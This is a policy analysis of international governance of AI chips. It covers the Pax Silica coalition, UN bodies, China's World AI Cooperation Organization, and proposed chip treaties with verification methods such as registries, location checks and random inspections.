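A common approach to export controls would most naturally come from the third or fifth group. The signatories also call for each country to enforce its existing rules more strongly. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Unlike Wassenaar members, the signatories have not agreed to report refused licences to one another. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, observes that they have no common control list or legally binding limits on exports to China.

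Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days but seem to have taken longer. On 24 November Chinese state media still counted ten signatories, and in December *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in*, an opinion piece by de Leeuw and Rezvani, described the Dutch government as about to sign. According to 观察者网, some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Until the Netherlands signs, the declaration covers most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but not the only maker of EUV machines. Taiwan, which has the leading foundry, has not signed either.

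### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive groups around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a longer reply by staff writers at the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of a large market. It adds that American controls have already helped China's own chipmakers grow.

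The August draft letter supports the complaint about exclusivity, since it would have made countries choose. The argument about costs is also reasonable, and several coalition members share it. But China has used its dominance in minerals in much the same way, which is one of the main reasons its neighbours want other suppliers. The newspaper also calls the coalition's principles "feeble", quoting Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which judged that Pax Silica had no mechanism to carry them out. Elcano wrote that in January, before anyone had proposed working groups, but none has yet produced a public result.

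China has so far responded mostly with statements, perhaps because the declarations have had little practical effect. By contrast, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia in 2025, China stopped the company's exports within days.

### An earlier agreement with a duty to meet

The Biden administration had already negotiated a legally binding supply chain agreement as part of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led economic grouping. Fourteen countries signed it in November 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. The signatories include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and seven ASEAN members, among them Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. Each government has to tell the others which sectors and goods it considers critical. A council then draws up plans for the goods that matter to several members, and it chose semiconductors as one of its first subjects.

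The agreement's most useful part is its crisis response network. Every member names officials whom the others can contact in an emergency. A member that faces or expects a shortage can ask for an emergency meeting, which the others must hold within 15 days. They then look for ways to help, such as buying goods jointly, finding other suppliers or arranging different shipping routes. No member has to release its own stocks or put another country's orders first.

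The Nexperia dispute shows how much such a duty might help. China stopped the chip exports on 4 October 2025, and the first real relief came almost four weeks later. If the affected governments had all belonged to a network like this one and used it at once, they would have met by 19 October. They could have compared stocks and identified which factories would run out first, but they could not have reopened the packaging plant in Dongguan.

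Pax Silica's members have no equivalent duty, even though they include the Netherlands and Germany, which are not in the Indo-Pacific agreement. Copying the 15-day rule would be an easy improvement, since it would take little more than officials' time. Because there is hardly any spare capacity for AI chips, the meeting would mostly be about who should wait. Members would then have to decide whether they were willing to share a shortage, which neither the agreement nor the two Pax Silica texts settle.

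### Proposals for a club of chip producers

Some Americans want a formal export control club limited to the states that make advanced chips and the machines for them. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a Just Security article on COCOM and its successors, favours such a group alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The STRIDE Act, proposed in Congress, would move in the same direction. Congress can direct US officials to pursue a club, but the details would depend on negotiation because US law cannot make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan accept the club's rules.

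The control list would be the easier part. The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines already overlap, and the EU has put many of the same items into its 500-series entries. Members could start with those and add thresholds for AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. They would also have to decide whether to cover computing power rented abroad, as well as repairs and spare parts, which matter a great deal for lithography machines. Each government would then write the list into its own law. Because the market is growing so fast, reviewing the list every few months would work better than following the annual schedule of Wassenaar's plenary.

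Voting rules would be harder to settle. Suppose the club had six members: the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under a consensus rule, any member could block a new entry, although none would have Russia's reasons for doing so. Under a two-thirds rule, four votes would be enough, so the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could forbid the servicing of EUV machines in China. ASML and its German suppliers would bear almost all of the loss, and the Dutch government would have little reason to join a club with that rule.

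A compromise would be to give a veto only to the members whose companies make the item in question. The Netherlands could block an entry on EUV machines but not one on memory, which South Korea or the United States could block. This would stop members with nothing at stake from obstructing a control, while protecting each producer from being outvoted on its own industry. But the Netherlands could then refuse every new limit on ASML, and the others would have to offer it something in return for its agreement, such as access to technology or help with the cost.

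Members would also need a rule for individual sales. Bringing back COCOM's veto would let American officials block a Dutch export licence directly, and European governments would very probably reject that. A more realistic model is the EU rule that a government must consult its partner before approving a sale the partner has refused. This would give members some protection from backfilling, where suppliers in one country make sales that another country has blocked.

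Taiwan would have to be a member for the group to cover TSMC, the leading foundry. Taiwan's role in Pax Silica suggests that an informal arrangement between export control agencies could include it more easily than a treaty between states. China would still object, and some European governments might prefer that Taiwan adopt the group's control list without joining.

### Chokepoints, speed and dependence on Washington

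Pax Silica has the membership that earlier bodies lacked. Its signatories include the home countries of ASML, SK Hynix, Samsung, Tokyo Electron and Nvidia, and Taiwan takes part as a partner. Russia and China have no vote. The coalition is weaker in minerals, and the Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India can meet its needs. The Council recommends a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore, so that less of it goes to China for processing.

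The coalition has also grown quickly, from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, whereas Wassenaar has admitted no new members since 2017. One reason is that governments can sign without asking their parliaments. De Leeuw and Rezvani complain that the Dutch parliament did not have to approve the Pax Silica Declaration because it is not a treaty. A future Dutch government could also abandon it without parliament's approval.

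Bean lists the common criticisms that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Being non-binding may matter least, because the 2023 understanding was not binding either, and it led the Dutch and Japanese governments to change their laws within eight months. But those talks covered a specific set of machines, and the United States could have restricted their companies through its own rules if the talks had failed. Pax Silica's members are discussing subjects ranging from lithium to undersea cables. A working group that concentrated on a few machines and memory chips would have a much better chance of achieving a similar result.

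Dependence on one government is a more serious weakness, because US policy keeps changing. Within about a year and a half, the United States announced a worldwide system of chip rationing, dropped it, drafted another and dropped that too. The Atlantic Council warns that members must see value in the coalition beyond the next three years, and by then the United States will have a new president. Even loyal members cannot be sure how Washington will treat them. Singapore, a founding signatory, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department named it as one of five countries that would need licences for advanced AI chips.

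## The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United Nations has 193 member states, but only its 15-member Security Council can order them all to control exports. It did so in 2004 for goods that could help terrorists build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is very unlikely to do the same for AI chips, because the United States and China each have a veto. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can only make recommendations. Since 2021 it has adopted resolutions, sponsored by China, against limits on technology exports to developing countries. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel described how unevenly the world's computing power is spread, and governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That month China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to widen access to AI. In November the organization was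 still preparing to start work.

### What each UN body can do

| Body | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states; nine must agree, with no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France | Can bind every UN member |
| General Assembly | 193 states, by majority | Recommendations to governments |
| Scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reports without policy recommendations |
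| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No votes; open to all governments | A summary by its two chairs |

Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971. A Security Council order would still affect TSMC, since Taiwan tends to follow UN sanctions voluntarily, but Taiwan's government would have no part in drafting it.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, shortly after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members when it finds a threat to peace. The resolution is aimed at terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors, and it gives every state three duties:

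1. Give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Make it a crime for them to make, acquire or use such weapons.
3. Keep account of related materials, guard them, police the borders, and control exports, transit and re-export, with penalties for offenders.

"Related materials" include equipment and technology on a national control list that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. A government that has listed AI chips could argue that they qualify, since weapons designers need powerful computers. The United States cited weapons of mass destruction when it introduced its chip controls in 2022. But the resolution only requires a state to have a licensing system. It does not specify which buyers Malaysia must refuse, so it does not support a policy of keeping chips from China.

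No one carries out inspections either. A committee of the Security Council's 15 members reads the reports states submit and matches governments that need help with those that can provide it. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but the committee cannot punish a state for having weak controls. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar still have no general export control system, 22 years after the Council told them to set one up.

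Several governments, including India and Pakistan, were uneasy about 15 states making law for everyone else, though Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution. If the Council tried to make law again, this time on chips, it would meet much stronger resistance, because chips are ordinary commercial goods and most Council members would be legislating about an industry they do not have.

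### Why a similar order on chips is unlikely

Resolution 1540 required the permanent members to give up almost nothing, since all five already had nuclear weapons and none wanted terrorists to have them. But China is the main target of the existing controls on advanced chips, and it would veto an order restricting them. The United States would just as surely veto an order to lift its controls or to share chips with countries it distrusts.

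However, the Council has already banned chip sales to North Korea. In December 2017 it responded to a North Korean missile test with Resolution 2397, which forbids every state to sell the country anything in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code. Those chapters cover computers and integrated circuits, including AI servers and their processors. China and Russia voted in favour. The permanent members can therefore agree to restrict computing hardware when they all see the buyer as a threat.

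In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions. The ban remains in force, but the UN no longer has independent experts to report who is breaking it. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team.

A narrower order on AI chips might have a chance of being adopted. The Council could require all states to license exports of advanced chips to keep them from terrorist groups and criminal networks, without restricting sales between states. That would give countries without a licensing system a reason to build one, and licensing records would help show where chips go. But the order would do little about misuse, since a criminal group can rent computing power or download a model far more easily than it can run a data centre.

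### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/234, sponsored by China, on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exporting materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes. It urged governments to cooperate more, without prejudice to their duties to stop the spread of weapons, and to drop restrictions that conflict with obligations they have accepted. The resolution does not mention chips, but its wording is broad enough to cover them.

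Fewer than 80 states voted for the resolution, more than 50 voted against, and dozens abstained. The opponents, including the United States, Japan and the members of the EU, argued that a new UN process would duplicate the meetings on peaceful cooperation already held under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. They also said that export controls help trade, because a supplier is more willing to sell sensitive equipment when it trusts the buyer's government to control it. Many of them suspected that China's real aim was to weaken Wassenaar and the other supplier clubs. A year later, the Assembly adopted a second version, Resolution 77/96, again with a divided vote.

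The developing countries' complaint has a firmer basis in nuclear and chemical trade than in chips. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can judge a refused export against the treaty's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. No treaty promises access to AI chips, so governments have no agreed way to tell an undue restriction from a reasonable one. China is also an awkward sponsor of the complaint because it requires licences to export gallium, germanium and rare earths, although these controls affect rich countries more than poor ones.

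The Assembly agrees much more easily on help. On 1 July 2024 it adopted another Chinese resolution, 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries. The resolution passed without a vote and with American support. It encourages governments to share knowledge and resources but does not press them to approve exports.

### What the scientific panel reported

The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue through Resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This seriously limits their ability to deal with chips, because exporting governments justify their chip controls mainly by military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two states to vote against.

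Two of the panel's 40 experts are American and two are Chinese. None is from the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, and a fuller report is due in 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have at least 80 per cent of the world market at their step of the chip supply chain. Cloud computing is less concentrated, with the three largest suppliers together holding more than 60 per cent.

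The panel also reported that 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in all other countries. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, but it counted chips by owner, whereas the panel counted known clusters by location.

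According to the report, a country that gets access to AI by renting models and computing power from abroad may lose control over which safeguards apply and how well the systems fit local needs. The panel therefore says that countries increasingly need computing capacity within their borders if they want autonomy and bargaining power. It suggests that countries form coalitions to pool money, chips, energy and skilled staff, because building advanced AI has become too expensive for most countries to do alone.

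The findings do not discuss export controls, even though these determine which countries may buy the chips. The closest they come is a remark that wider access to computing would reduce the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and open new markets for suppliers. They also do not discuss chip smuggling or tracking, and the report says only that the geopolitics of critical minerals needs more study.

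Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because these would have politicised its evidence. This caution is justified, but the panel could still study the effects of export controls without recommending for or against them. It could estimate, for example, how much longer universities wait for chips in countries where the sale needs an American licence. Governments on both sides of the argument have very little independent evidence of that kind.

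### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, and more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog. The agenda had four themes. The one on closing the gap between countries covered hardware directly, by including help for developing countries to build capacity in high-performance computing, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

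Tanner and colleagues report that, in the more than 1,500 written submissions made during the preparations, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The United States sent working-level officials, and its speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker warned of a race to the bottom.

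EJIL: Talk! compared the national statements and found that human rights divided the participants. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 developing countries, China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The statements offered little on where governments could address AI as a danger to peace and security. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred throughout, and EJIL: Talk! considers it the most likely to lead to commitments.

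No government made a binding commitment on chips or computing power in Geneva, and the meeting had no authority to adopt one. The Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, is the last its present mandate provides for, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term. Members will have to renew the Dialogue's mandate if they want it to oversee anything lasting.

### The fund that has not opened

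The UN's most concrete ideas on computing access came from an advisory body that Guterres set up in October 2023. Its final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a global fund for AI. The fund would take money and donated computing time, and would pay for shared facilities where researchers from poorer countries could train and adapt models. A network of training centres would teach them to use the machines. The body also proposed the scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the Assembly created both within a year.

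The fund has made less progress. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments only asked Guterres to suggest ways of financing AI capacity through voluntary contributions. He took up the idea of a fund and in February 2026 set a target of $3 billion. In July 2026 the scientific panel still described the fund as a proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide whether to keep asking for the money.

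Creating a panel costs little, but a fund needs donors, and the governments with most of the chips have no obligation to contribute. A $3 billion fund is small by the industry's standards. The panel's report puts the largest American cloud companies' planned investment for 2026 at about $770 billion, or $3 billion roughly every day and a half.

Companies could also donate computing time to the fund from their own data centres. Several potential donors are represented on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. Its members include Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So far, though, the commission has prioritised the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. An article in Tech Policy Press argues more broadly that the UN's approach entrenches the concentration of power its own panel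 warns about. This is a real risk if the fund only hands out credits for American cloud services, because its users would still depend on the same few companies.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025 at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, where he also complained of a shortage of AI chips. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November the organisation had 38 founding members.

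*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement, which creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions no power to bind or inspect members and does not refer to chips or computing power. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the new organisation's aims.

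China stated its position on hardware more clearly in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023 and which China (2025) submitted again to a UN committee on science and technology. Guterres called the new organisation a "natural development" of that initiative. In it, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it means American export controls. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation that covers eight areas, including computing. Chinese-built data centres abroad would be the natural way to carry out the computing part. But China's output of AI chips is still small and its own companies want most of it, so it has few to share.

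China was the first member to ratify the agreement, in November. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries (quoted in 曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

Supporters of the World AI Cooperation Organization see it as a way for countries outside the American coalition to take part. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said the organization could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica in June, so it will be one of the first countries affected if the United States carries out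 its threat to make countries choose between the two groups.

Tanner and colleagues heard critics at a policy meeting in July describe the World AI Cooperation Organization as more of an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. The critics said that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing free AI models than through diplomacy. Some feared that the organisation and Pax Silica together would split global discussion of AI into two camps. The remark about Africa looks unfair, since about a third of the first signatories were African. The absence of Western members matters more for chips, because the home governments of Nvidia and ASML are outside the organisation. China is probably the only member that holds a chokepoint in the AI chip supply chain, through its mineral refining.

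### Where a universal body could start

Sharing access to computing is the most promising first task for a body open to all states. Most governments asked for this before Geneva, and it doesn't require anyone to give up an export control. A UN fund could rent computing time in existing data centres, without shipping any chips, and give it to universities, hospitals and small companies in countries that have little. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a $3 billion fund could keep about 137,000 of them running for a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's total in May 2026 but far more than most countries have.

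Renting would also avoid much of the conflict over who may own chips. A supplier could see roughly how much computing power each user consumed and stop the service if someone misused it. The fund would still have to decide who qualifies. The UN cannot easily exclude Iran or Russia from a programme open to all members, and American law would prevent American companies from serving many users there. Donors could avoid this problem by choosing which countries their contributions support, but that would make the fund less universal. Recipients would also remain dependent on foreign data centres, so the panel's concern about autonomy is a reason to spend part of the money on regional facilities.

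Voluntary tracking could come second. The General Assembly set a precedent in 1991 with the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their yearly exports and imports of tanks, warships and other major weapons. A similar register for AI chips would show how many chips each exporter reported shipping to a country and how many that country reported receiving. It would need only a majority vote in the Assembly, whereas a body with inspectors would need its own treaty.

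A chip register could lose participants, as the arms register did. More than 120 governments reported to the arms register in its best years, but participation later fell by about half. China stopped reporting for almost a decade because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its reports. The dispute over Taiwan would be a bigger problem for chips, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones and a register without Taiwan's exports would miss the start of the supply chain. Each government could instead report sales by companies based in its country, so the United States would declare Nvidia's sales regardless of where TSMC had made the chips.

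A universal body could do less to secure supply, because it has no factories and no authority over the companies that own them. It might publish information about shortages, as the Agricultural Market Information System has done for grain since 2011. The G20, a group of large economies, created that system after food prices rose sharply, and the UN's food agency hosts it. But while governments know roughly how much wheat their countries hold, chipmakers keep their stocks and order books secret and would probably share the figures only in an emergency.

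Restricting chips would have to come last, and for most purposes it would depend on direct talks between the United States and China. Participants in the July meeting expected the UN to achieve little on AI unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, and one thought the UN would do best to coordinate existing bodies. The fund is a better test of what the UN can do by itself. It needs no Security Council vote, and governments willing to pay for it could announce their contributions when the Dialogue meets in May.

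## Proposals for a chip treaty and an inspecting agency

No treaty on AI chips exists, but researchers have described in detail what one could contain. In one design, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had approved how they regulate AI. Another would make it possible to halt large training runs anywhere in the world. The most complete text, from November 2025, would put the United States and China jointly in charge of a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. All of these depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could already verify a declared stock of chips by checking a fairly small sample, but they would struggle to find chips a government had hidden. Most of the devices that could show what a chip is calculating do not exist yet.

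### Chips as the reward for membership

In mid-2023 the UN secretary-general, the Pope and several companies and academics called for an "IAEA for AI", but nobody explained in much detail how it would work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supplies many of the missing details by proposing two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for training the most powerful models, check that members followed them and help poorer members benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to inspection in much the same way.

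At first, the agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as active members. Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. Each member would make its companies report their largest training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect the models from theft and let independent testers examine them. The rules would apply to runs above about 10^26 calculations, a threshold Belfield expects governments to raise over time.

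The agency would start with light checks, comparing what companies had promised with what they did, and then add remote monitoring. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest data centres, where inspectors would pick racks at random and look for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

A state that broke the rules would lose its chip imports until it complied. Belfield thinks this would hurt because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would not keep a country competitive for long. Importers would therefore have a reason to join even if they doubted that AI was dangerous. Producers would have a reason to refuse sales to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules.

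The penalty of losing access to chips would work best against countries that import them and have no other supplier, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Belfield concedes that these countries might resent it, as many states resent the division between nuclear powers and everyone else. The penalty would be much weaker against the United States, which designs most of the chips and protects the allies that make them. China has already lost access to the best chips, so it has less to lose. Belfield answers that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain that access, but the offer is worth less when the United States changes its controls for reasons unrelated to safety, as it did with the H200.

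Belfield compares the agency with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify each country's regulation and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The UN's aviation body works in a similar way. Governments would accept such an organisation more easily because foreign inspectors would not need to enter data centres, but the scheme would fail if a national regulator helped its own companies to cheat.

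### A button to stop training

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for preventing training runs above a set size. They focus on how to enforce a pause and do not assume that governments are ready to agree to one. The system would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. They argue that it would fail if any of the three were missing.

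Some proposals for a chip treaty compare enforcement with tax collection. Employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can avoid paying it, and a chip that blocks computing jobs above a permitted size would similarly prevent violations in advance. Auditors later look for people who paid too little, as inspectors would look for undeclared training. Regulators could then fine a data centre or seize its chips.

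A panel of experts would revise the size limit regularly. If a new model matched an older one's test results with half the computing power, for example, the panel could lower the limit. This would keep the rule relevant, though companies that had built data centres under the old limit would oppose each reduction.

The harder political problem is who would control remote shutdown. Ansari points out that it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over other countries' data centres. The IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. Several governments could share the authority, with a shutdown requiring most of them to agree, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

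### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Four of its researchers have proposed a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each.

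The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but people could keep using existing models.

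An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join and suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

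Members would have these duties for chips:

1. Within 120 days, move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site.
2. Give the technical body a register of these chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.
3. Announce any transfer 14 days in advance and wait for approval.
4. Count broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.
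5. Refuse, as a rule, to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members.

A member would need the council's consent to sell a chipmaking machine to another member. ASML could therefore supply a factory in South Korea only if the United States and China both agreed, and the Dutch government would no longer have the final decision on its most valuable export. In return, members could keep buying and using chips, which non-members could not count on.

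A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries see all the technical body's data and use their own satellites and intelligence services to look for suspicious sites.

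Penalties begin with extra monitoring, confiscation of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters cheating better than a vague one. But Iran's refusal to resume nuclear monitoring under threat of attack suggests that a government that expected to be bombed if relations broke down would be reluctant to give its rivals a list of its data centres.

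A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. This condition is meant to stop members from keeping the equipment when they leave, as North Korea kept its plutonium plants when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably ignore the condition, and the other members would then have to rely on sanctions or force.

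The institute's researchers accept that the political will for all this does not exist. They suggest starting with a hotline between American and Chinese officials, private exchanges about large data centres and joint tests of inspection methods.

### Following a chip from the factory

Tracking would begin at the factories, which would report how many processors and memory stacks they produced so that inspectors could check one figure against the other. A Blackwell chip needs eight stacks, so if memory makers reported selling eight million stacks for Blackwells and Nvidia reported only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 800,000 stacks.

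Each finished chip would have a unique number in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Every later owner would record the sale. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded owner would have to explain where it went, which would encourage sellers to vet their customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A registry would have led investigators to the last buyer on record, though it would not have shown where the chips ended up.

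The final owner would declare the data centre where the chip was running, and inspectors could visit to compare the serial numbers with the register. It would be much harder to find out what the chip was calculating. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on chips, and the main ones for a treaty are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it could do | Readiness in April 2026 |
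|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Confirm that declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Reveal unusual flows through third countries | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | Find large computing sites | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Chip registry | Show who last held a chip | Needs engineering work |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
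| Meters on chips | Count the calculations a chip has made | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Confirm that a training run matched its declaration | Needs research |
| Off-switches on chips | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval on chips | Let a run start only if several governments agree | Speculative |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could travel farther and back in that time. Several such computers in different places can narrow down the chip's position. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Many H100s already have the secure hardware that the method needs.

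Electricity use is a crude sign of AI training, since a data centre that models the climate can look much like one that trains AI. Software can identify training more reliably by examining how the processors and network behave. In one set of tests it recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time, but the operators were not trying to disguise their work.

No monitoring device on a chip will be completely secure against a government that owns the chip and has a specialist laboratory, but Ansari argues that complete security is unnecessary. Tampering with thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage it left, much as they check the seals on containers of nuclear material. A flaw hidden in the design or introduced at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run, so members would want to examine the design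 and test sample chips themselves.

The methods closest to use can show where chips are, but most methods that could show what chips are doing still need research. Belfield's plan could therefore begin with a registry and add the rest later. A ban on large training runs would have to be enforced before those methods are ready, so Scher and colleagues would station inspectors permanently at declared sites and switch off any chips whose use could not be verified.

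### What a random check can find

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips, but 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. Inspectors choose 300 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips. Each choice has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

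*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent*

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1 per cent of ten million chips were missing, 300 checks would work as well as they would for a smaller stock with the same share missing. Detecting a smaller share would take many more checks.

| Missing from 1,000,000 declared chips | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
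|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 per cent | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 3 per cent | About 30,000 |

The treaty's limit determines how small a loss of chips inspectors must be able to detect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their limit of 10^24 calculations. At the same rate, 100 H100s would take about four months and 10,000 a little over a day, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to notice quite small losses. Under Belfield's threshold of 10^26, 100 H100s would take more than 30 years and 10,000 about four months, so 300 checks would find most of the losses that mattered.

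The calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random, that nobody can fake a chip's identity, and that the state cannot move chips around to cover for missing ones. A missing chip also doesn't prove cheating, because someone may have thrown it away or mistyped its number. That is why the draft treaty has strict rules on disposal.

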